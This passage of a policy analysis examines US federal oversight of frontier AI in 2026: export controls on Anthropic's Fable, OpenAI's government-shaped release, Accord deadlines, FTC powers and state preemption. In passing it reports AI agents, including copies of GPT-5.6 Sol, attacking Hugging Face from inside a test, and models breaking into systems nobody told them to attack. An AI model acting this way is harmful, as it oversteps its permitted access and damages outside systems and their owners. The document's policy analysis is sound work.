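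Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the act lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick asserted such a risk in the letter. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be true if he stated the legal finding but not the facts behind it, which is how Anthropic described the letter.

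Reddie traces the decision to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that a researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when House members questioned him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself and that CAISI did this kind of assessment. He acknowledged that no other department had formally reviewed the decision, but said the law did not require such a review.

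Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and the letter gave no details to check the claim against.

Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. This was roughly the kind of review that the June order invites, but it did not protect the company from a ban days after release.

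Obernolte, Liccardo, Lieu and Franklin, two Republicans and two Democrats, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would restore access, and who would decide. A published rule would normally answer most of these questions in advance.

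The department kept leverage over Anthropic after withdrawing the licence requirement. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short, as Reuters reported in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic therefore has a reason to consult officials about its next model that it would not have under the June order alone.

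### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. OpenAI had shown officials the models and its plans beforehand. It wrote that "at their request" it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, before a wider release. This is the clearest case of a company changing a launch after officials had looked at a model, and the account comes from the company itself.

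The extent of the officials' involvement is less certain. Bloomberg reported that they were approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which called the launch the first by an American company under a government-managed access list. OpenAI acknowledged only that it had told the government who the participants were, which does not confirm that it needed permission to give them access.

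Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But Altman told staff in a memo that it was not "our preferred long term model", according to The Information and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On X, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers".

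An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. If so, the action against Anthropic did not start those talks. But by the time OpenAI had to decide, it had seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor and would have known that refusing might hurt the company.

### Does every release now need approval?

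Both of these cases date from June, before agencies finished the voluntary framework. The evidence for a standing system of approval is weaker.

Much of the evidence comes from a CNBC report of 17 July, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was taking over decisions about which companies could use the latest models. One said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. An unnamed White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Quartz (2026) covered the same report, including the denial, so it is not independent confirmation.

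Even if CNBC's sources were right, officials would approve only the partners who get early access to a model, and the developer could still decide when to sell it to the public. The June order already gives officials a part in choosing those partners, so the reported change would give the government sole control of a decision it now shares with developers.

The best evidence is a public statement by Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, BIS. At the July hearing, Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. This is consistent with the order's licensing clause, which leaves the government's other powers intact. A company that hears this may reasonably doubt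 that it is free to refuse.

"Approval before release" still overstates what this evidence establishes. Officials blocked one model after its launch, persuaded one company to release another in stages, and warned the other companies. The unpublished framework may require more. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unresolved. Transformer's remark in December was a short aside in an article about bills and gave no new example. It fairly describes the pressure on leading developers but doesn't reliably indicate what happens to each model they release.

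### The SI Force and its deadline

The administration has also begun to set deadlines under the Accord. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the White House's account, summarised by Reuters in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date.

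Hashim and colleagues wrote that the SI Force "set" the auditor deadline, but the White House said the companies had "agreed" to it. Under either description, the commitment has no stated penalty. The dates do fix one of the Accord's faults, because from January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor. In its summary, the White House mentioned no change to the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

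According to the summary, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than its task under the Accord of checking whether a company's controls work as intended. This may just be loose wording in a press statement. If officials meant it literally, the companies have agreed to something more demanding than what they signed in September.

The SI Force must also consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Officials who ask companies for voluntary steps therefore work with someone who can investigate those companies. This could make companies more likely to agree, and it could also tempt officials to offer leniency in an investigation in exchange for cooperation elsewhere. There is no public evidence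 that they have done so.

### What existing law can stop

Export controls are the strongest of the existing powers because the government can use them quickly and against a single company. Although they formally concern foreigners, they ended all public access in June. They also apply partly within a company, since its foreign employees count as foreign persons. But they would not stop American staff from training a dangerous model or running it in a poorly isolated test. They also do not help with models built abroad. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a licence requirement cannot retrieve the copies.

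The legal basis is also doubtful. When a customer abroad types a question and receives an answer, the model stays on its servers, and the customer never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. The government would probably reply that customers can distill the model, which means asking it a vast number of questions and using the answers to train an imitation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version.

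Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control such access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in named countries to justify a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

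Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. That may prove right in the end, but a company with the better legal argument can still lose sales before a court rules. The June controls interrupted sales for 18 days. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, perhaps leaving the court with little to decide.

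The government can put pressure on AI companies through procurement, because its purchasing decisions affect their revenue. In the spring, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reported in July that a judge had thrown the directive out, but the account is brief and secondhand, so it is weak evidence of where the case stands. Agencies can use procurement to exclude a model from federal work or make testing a condition of a contract, but they cannot use it to keep the model from the public, and they have less leverage when they badly want the product.

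Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against deceptive claims, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. This could cover some broken safety pledges. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had examined its model, the FTC would have an ordinary case. A missed 31 December deadline would be harder to pursue, because a company that breaks a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would need to show, for instance, that the company never meant to keep the promise or misled customers about having kept it.

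Altman promised "employee-level access" for evaluators during a policy debate, so a court might doubt that customers relied on the promise. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its commitment to pause, is at even less risk from the FTC. Perversely, the FTC also can't pursue a developer for breaking a promise if the developer never made one. The commission could still allege unfairness, but it would have to show that the developer's conduct caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

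An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that Ferguson's commission is already investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That would improve on the summer's voluntary inquiries, in which OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could examine. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn little unless one ends in a complaint or a settlement. For a first violation of section 5, the commission usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he is not an obvious ally of those who want new legislation.

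Criminal law mostly reaches people who misuse a model. The June order makes such cases a priority for prosecutors, but it does not thereby require developers to test anything. Prosecuting a developer is difficult when its model broke into a system that nobody had told it to attack, because prosecutors must prove intent, as Ohm described to Hawley's committee. Criminal penalties directly affect releases only when they back another power, as they did in Lutnick's letter.

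Hawley prefers civil liability as a remedy, but it normally applies only after an injury, so judges would not routinely examine a model beforehand. The victim also has to know about the injury, and the first organisations that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had not known about them.

### Informal power or a written rule?

These powers lend some support to the view that the critics understate federal control. Beyer called AI development a "wild west" ten days before the order against Anthropic, so he could hardly have taken it into account. The phrase is harder to defend now that the order has led to one of the most abrupt product withdrawals in the industry's history. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, described the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict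 advanced models.

The control was also very narrow. From 26 June, officials had a say in who could use GPT-5.6 outside OpenAI, but not in how OpenAI itself used the model. About two weeks later, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that series, were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test.

The power to intervene also does not oblige the government to examine models. Beyer's main complaint was that companies may release models without meaningful evaluation, and the law still allows this. Lutnick could have let Fable stay online, and no critic could have forced him to explain why.

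Others object to the kind of control rather than the amount. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing because officials imposed it after release, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It also observed that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. That suspicion harms the public as well as Anthropic, because people had little reason to believe officials about Fable even if they were right, and nobody had a standard for proving them wrong.

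Rep. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. This may hurt smaller developers most. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies have read the unpublished framework, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that negotiates with the White House every month can guess what officials want, but a start-up would have to release a model to find out.

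Some of the president's allies object too. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, wants less control, whereas Meeks wants rules that apply equally to everyone. Sacks warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Informal power does have the advantage of speed. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, a year-long rulemaking would have been useless, while a letter took effect in an evening. The department was also able to reverse its decision quickly. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A badly drafted statute could keep a harmless model off the market for far longer than 18 days.

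The need for speed may justify an emergency power, but that power can still have published criteria, a time limit and an appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the night of the order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Some improvements would not need Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control using an existing category for newly sensitive technology. Every developer would then know the threshold, although the legal doubts about remote access would remain.

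Judging by the events of June, an informal system is worse than a written rule with the same scope, though probably better than having no way to stop a dangerous model. Under a published threshold, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to fix and whom to ask for a review. Instead, it got the ban on its models lifted by negotiating with the official who had imposed it.

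## What is the case for a voluntary and flexible approach?

The administration presents its policy as a balance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Officials had trouble finding that balance. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, they weighed the agencies' need to prepare for disruptive models against the wish to regulate technology companies lightly. They pulled a similar plan in May after Sacks raised concerns about its effect on the industry.

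Some people who favour a light approach want no new federal duties for now, while others want a narrow statute.

### Keeping pace with the models

The defenders' best argument is probably that Congress "will not write technical requirements fast enough to keep pace with frontier systems", as Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, writes in Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*. In late 2024 most people knew AI for simple tasks such as looking things up and generating images, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Two years later, frontier models were solving long problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A detailed statute written in 2024 might well have addressed the wrong dangers. Testing methods are changing too, so a law that prescribed today's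 tests could oblige companies to keep running them after better ones existed.

The state laws' definition of a "critical safety incident" probably left out most of the summer's break-ins, and fixing it will take another vote in each legislature.

O'Bagy, however, wants a federal statute that sets "durable statutory principles" and directs NIST to develop the tests and measurement tools. She also thinks the most advanced models should face stronger expectations on evaluation and security planning than ordinary ones. Her argument is a good reason to keep technical detail out of legislation, but it doesn't show that companies should be free to refuse a test.

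### Two meanings of flexibility

"Flexible" can mean that the government is free not to act, or that a statute requires an agency to act but lets it revise the technical standards as it learns more.

The June order's benchmark covers only cyber skills. If a new model turned out to be unusually good at designing pathogens, Trump could extend the benchmark to biology the next day, but the developer could still decline the test. If Congress had required developers to have frontier models tested before release and had left the choice of tests to NIST, the agency could add a biology test without a new vote, and every covered developer would have to run it.

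The June order already lets officials revise technical standards, since the agencies can change the classified benchmark without asking Congress. It lacks only a requirement that developers submit their models. Congress could add that requirement and leave the benchmark as easy to change as it is now.

Even if Congress delegates standards to an agency, writing a binding rule can take a year or more, and an understaffed agency may leave an outdated standard in place. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, so Congress would have to spell out what NIST may revise.

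Many of the critics want this kind of flexibility. Beyer's earlier bill would leave transparency requirements to the FTC. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a bill from Gottheimer and Lawler that would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents. Under Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess developers, and a company's duties would depend on its revenue and resources. Sanders and Casar are an exception because they propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, although their pause on advanced development would last only until a federal regulator set safety rules.

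The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is usually suspicious of regulation, but its technology writer, Londono, also wants a statute. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argued that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaced the differing state laws. After the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) described an opening for "sensible, light-touch regulation" that dealt with core concerns.

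The freedom not to act therefore needs its own defence, and Vice President JD Vance offered one after the Accord meeting. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he said, "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," and if that fails, "then build it out from there". Waiting has value when a government expects to learn something, because a mistaken statute is hard to repeal, but it is riskier when delay might lead to disaster. In the remarks IANS reported, Vance named no event or date that would persuade him the old approach had failed. The summer's break-ins were already public by then, so anyone who wants to wait should probably say what further evidence they need.

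### China and the cost of delay

Trump's main objection to new rules is that they would help China. On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes beating China as an "existential priority" for the White House.

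It is reasonable to worry that a federal statute would bind American developers but not their Chinese competitors. If a rule delayed each American release by six months and Chinese models were six months behind, the United States could lose its lead and any military advantage that comes with it. Customers abroad might then switch to Chinese models that American safety rules don't cover.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", but he gave no figures in the posts that the Associated Press and MeriTalk quoted. CNBC's report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in July suggests a much smaller gap, at least among publicly released models. A month of testing would do little harm if the lead were large, while any delay would do more harm if it were small. However,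 a small lead would also mean that light regulation had not kept competitors far behind.

The delay depends on the rule. A compulsory version of the June order's review, with the same 30-day limit, would delay a release by at most a month, or less if testers worked while the developer prepared its launch. An open-ended licensing process could take far longer, and a pause would stop work. The China argument is therefore much stronger against Sanders and Casar's bill than against Gottheimer's proposal.

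An agreement in which China accepted the same limits would answer much of this objection. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Altman, whose company competes with Chinese developers, had written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and wanted the government's help with international coordination.

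Trump also warned against killing "the Golden Goose", and some evidence supports this concern. The Associated Press credits the AI buildout with a large share of economic growth in his second term. It also reports that share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development. Investors evidently thought a slower buildout would be expensive, but they were not reacting to a proposal for safety tests.

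The libertarian magazine Reason interprets Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as letting the Energy Department nationalise a technology that the department considers too dangerous. Its article *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that fewer people will advance the frontier if the government can take over a company whose product is too good. This is a good argument against a power to seize companies, but it does not apply to a testing requirement without that power.

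### Is existing law enough?

In another post on 14 September, Trump claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As proof, he said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. After the Accord meeting, he told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that".

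Vance made the same case more carefully. In IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield*, he relied on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. He also pointed to the FTC and the Justice Department, which can act when a product harms people or fails to work as advertised. He had reservations about an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, because "most bureaucrats just know way less" than the people building the products. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 also favoured existing agencies over a new AI regulator, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

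Existing law applies to small developers as well as large ones, and courts can use it to address harms that no legislator predicted. Vance also opposed giving AI companies a protection like Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. His position on liability is close to Hawley's, who is one of the companies' harshest critics.

But these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Vance's complaint about bureaucrats also counts against his own alternative. If officials know too little to test a model, FTC lawyers and judges may know too little to decide whether its developer was careless, though they would have an accident to study and expert witnesses to explain it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, told MeriTalk that companies need stronger incentives to prevent harm to people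 and critical infrastructure.

Trump's version is weaker because it depends on who is president. The next president will inherit the powers that his administration used against Anthropic, and may use them more harshly or not at all.

### Would a disaster ruin the company?

*President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, predicts that the market will enforce the Accord because a developer whose model caused a disaster could face lawsuits, lost customers, collapsing trust and a backlash from investors. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology, according to The Western Journal. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned," as quoted in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

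Companies have acted on such reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work over the summer, and Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company that cared only about next quarter's results would be unlikely to make these choices.

But on the day of the Accord, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the prospect of a scandal did not make them careful enough.

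Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI much either. On the same day, when the attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Reuters put its March valuation at $852 billion. The higher figure is what OpenAI hoped for, and investors might react very differently to an attack that killed people.

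Anthropic's leaked prospectus, a document for potential shareholders, warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list every conceivable danger in such documents, so the warning is not an admission. But Anthropic evidently expected people to buy shares despite the warning.

Customers can punish only the failures they notice. They will notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they cannot see that a developer has left a test environment connected to the internet. The worst incident of the summer involved a prototype that no customer had used. Also, a company can lose no more than it owns, even if it is ruined.

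Competitors might watch each other more closely, since they have the expertise and each would gain from exposing a rival. Musk described the signatories' plan to develop standards together as "generally grading each other's homework". Under that arrangement, each company also has a reason to be lenient, because its rivals will soon be assessing its work.

### Start-ups and large developers

Heavy rules could protect the largest companies from competition. If a safety audit cost $5 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank might have to close.

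On the day of the June order, Morgan Reed, president of the Association for Competitive Technology, called an "FDA-style" review before release "unworkable, duplicative, and especially harmful" to small companies. The trade group describes its members as start-ups and small technology businesses. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had publicly used the FDA comparison in May, while the administration was considering compulsory vetting. Townhall also warns that heavy regulation would stifle start-ups and raise prices.

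Neither the association's statement nor Townhall's article estimates what compliance would cost. Reed describes his members as businesses "building useful AI tools on top of those models", which suggests that most of the cost would fall on others. Such businesses would not have to audit a frontier model, but they might get new models a little later, or pay more for them if developers passed on their costs. These burdens are real but unlikely to put many companies out of business.

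A start-up that trained its own frontier model would have more reason to complain, but a revenue threshold like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would exempt it while it was small.

Voluntary schemes can favour large companies too. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that the June order's framework could turn into "a de facto gatekeeping process" if federal buyers or trusted partners came to expect participation. Just after six companies signed an Accord promising to meet regularly and establish standards, Vance said he did not want the "four or five biggest model companies" to form "a sort of unified cartel". An agency writing standards under a statute would at least have to let smaller companies comment.

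### What cooperation can obtain

One argument for a voluntary approach is that testers need a company's cooperation. Engineers at a willing company can explain how they trained the model, switch off its filters and suggest where to look for problems, while a reluctant company can hand over the model and answer each question as narrowly as its lawyers allow. Officials can in turn tell the company about threats they know of from classified sources. A company that expects a fine has less reason to be so open, and may even search less hard for incidents that it would then have to report.

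The White House relies on this idea. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the June order, in which Trump promises to "work closely with industry" so that secure technology reaches users quickly. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that after the Accord meeting, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies seem to have been willing. In May, unnamed sources told Axios that the leading labs wanted the government's help in getting cyber defence tools to defenders faster. CAISI had also begun making voluntary testing agreements with developers.

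Speed matters most for cyber defence. "The best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense," Vance said. If a hospital needs a new model to find security flaws in its network, a month-long argument over testing rules could do harm.

However, compulsory oversight does not have to end this kind of cooperation. Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants work with plant staff every day, even though the operators cannot send the inspectors away. Government testers could share classified knowledge under a mandatory scheme, as they can under a voluntary one. A statute could also reward openness, for example by reducing the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own mistake.

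The companies have also cooperated only as far as they wished. OpenAI, for example, set limits on METR and Redwood's review. After Kessler's warning to companies that stayed away, it is hard to know how much of the companies' cooperation with government is voluntary.

### Should Congress wait?

On 13 September Speaker Johnson told NBC that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, as WLRN noted, and a bill written in five days during a public alarm would probably have been bad. Later that month Vance, citing COVID, said, "I don't think anybody regulates well in the middle of a panic." But he also said rules "can actually make us safer" if they are careful and deliberate.

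Vance also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any new regime so they could "make it stick", according to ANI's *US Vice President JD Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. Obernolte and Trahan had used the same reasoning in June to argue for a statute.

Lawmakers had already been working on AI policy for years, which weakens Johnson's argument. The House task force finished its work in 2024. Sens. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced an AI safety bill in 2023 and were still revising it with Cruz in September 2026. If Johnson wanted a slower process, he could have set a timetable for one. Two weeks later, he was promising "steady hands" and no legislation, Roll Call reported.

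Congress can also act early and still correct its mistakes. It could pass a law that expires after three years unless members renew it, or start with a duty to report incidents and require testing later. A temporary law would give developers less certainty, but lawmakers would get evidence from it that they can't get by waiting.

### Where the companies stand

Several of the companies that a light approach is meant to protect have asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Many people doubt this could happen, according to Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați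 monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s coverage. But Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down.

OpenAI has since backed the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. Huang and Zuckerberg, by contrast, have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for its own products. The Accord's supporters also differed in what they expected of it. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the document only "a start".

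The administration distrusts these requests. Vance said they felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", though he did not specify what he thought the companies wanted. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two objections do not fit together well, because a rule that bankrupted the leading developers would not give them an advantage.

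Vance also told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop, Antena 3 reported. But a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors. An honest executive might therefore want regulation, since a rule that binds every developer lets each of them slow down without falling behind. An executive would also call for regulation if the real aim was to hold back newer competitors.

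The details of what companies support are easier to check from outside than their motives. A CDT paper that Miranda Bogen co-wrote in September warns of "regulatory moats", rules that keep competitors out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Companies may find it easier to accept rules about rare disasters than rules about their products' everyday effects on people.

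Supporting outside evaluators also commits a company to little if nothing has to happen when they find a problem. Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says such testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act contains one such tool: the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. OpenAI would give up a good deal of freedom under that clause, so its support for the bill is better evidence of sincerity than its signature on the Accord. If Congress negotiates the bill, OpenAI's decision whether to defend the clause will be a stronger test.

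## Should states be free to set their own rules?

Congress has not passed a statute, so most of the US law written specifically for frontier developers is state law. Critics such as Beyer therefore object that the federal government declines to set binding rules while also trying to stop the states from setting them. Each policy is defensible alone, since an administration could keep federal rules light and let California set stricter ones, or seek a single national rule and ask Congress to make it strong. But if both policies succeeded, neither the federal government nor the states would regulate frontier developers.

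### What the December 2025 order does

The White House argues in its order that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The order directs the administration to ask Congress for a national standard and, in the meantime, to act against the most "onerous" state laws.

Litigation is the most direct method. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

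The order also puts states' federal money at risk. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until 11 March, to publish a list of onerous state laws. As far as federal law allows, a state on the list would lose "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, under the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, which extends high-speed internet to places without it. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that already had an AI law could then qualify for those grants by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

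A less noticed section may matter more to frontier developers. It directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Most of what California and New York require of these companies is reporting and disclosure. But the FCC has only the powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that those powers cover how a company trains or tests an AI model.

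### Who can override a state law

MeriTalk wrote that Trump's order "preempted most state AI laws", which is a common mistake. The order did not override any state laws, so a developer in California had the same legal duties after he signed it as before.

Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Congress can override state law by statute, and an agency can do so by rule if a statute gives it the power. A court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. A president's instruction to executive branch officials cannot invalidate a state law, but it can direct them to pursue a lawsuit or a rule.

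Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) compares the order with two cases in which Congress chose uniformity. Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares, routes and services when it deregulated the airlines. The Clean Air Act left states little room to set their own emission limits for new cars without a federal waiver. The administration is trying to reach a similar result for AI through lawsuits and executive coordination. The task force's existence alone does not change any company's obligations.

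Its lawyers may struggle with the argument about interstate commerce. Courts stop states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening trade between states too heavily, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A judge might treat software differently, but a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how a company operates outside the state.

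Grant conditions raise a separate legal problem because Congress decides what federal money is for, and agencies can't freely add their own terms. Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order an "illegal power grab", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Six days after the signing, he introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending money to carry out the order.

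The order also told two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal, so the administration evidently knew that it needed Congress. The resulting four-page National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026 recommends that "Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the request covers state laws regulating AI development, which would include the frontier laws.

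The framework is not binding. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a set of recommendations that includes "targeted" preemption and warns against vague standards and open-ended liability. The framework's own term "undue burdens" is fairly vague, and Congress would have to decide which burdens are undue. Senators had already voted 99–1 against a much broader moratorium the previous summer.

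### The lawsuit against Colorado

The order criticized one state law, a Colorado statute against "algorithmic discrimination". It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. Musk's xAI sued to block the statute on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April.

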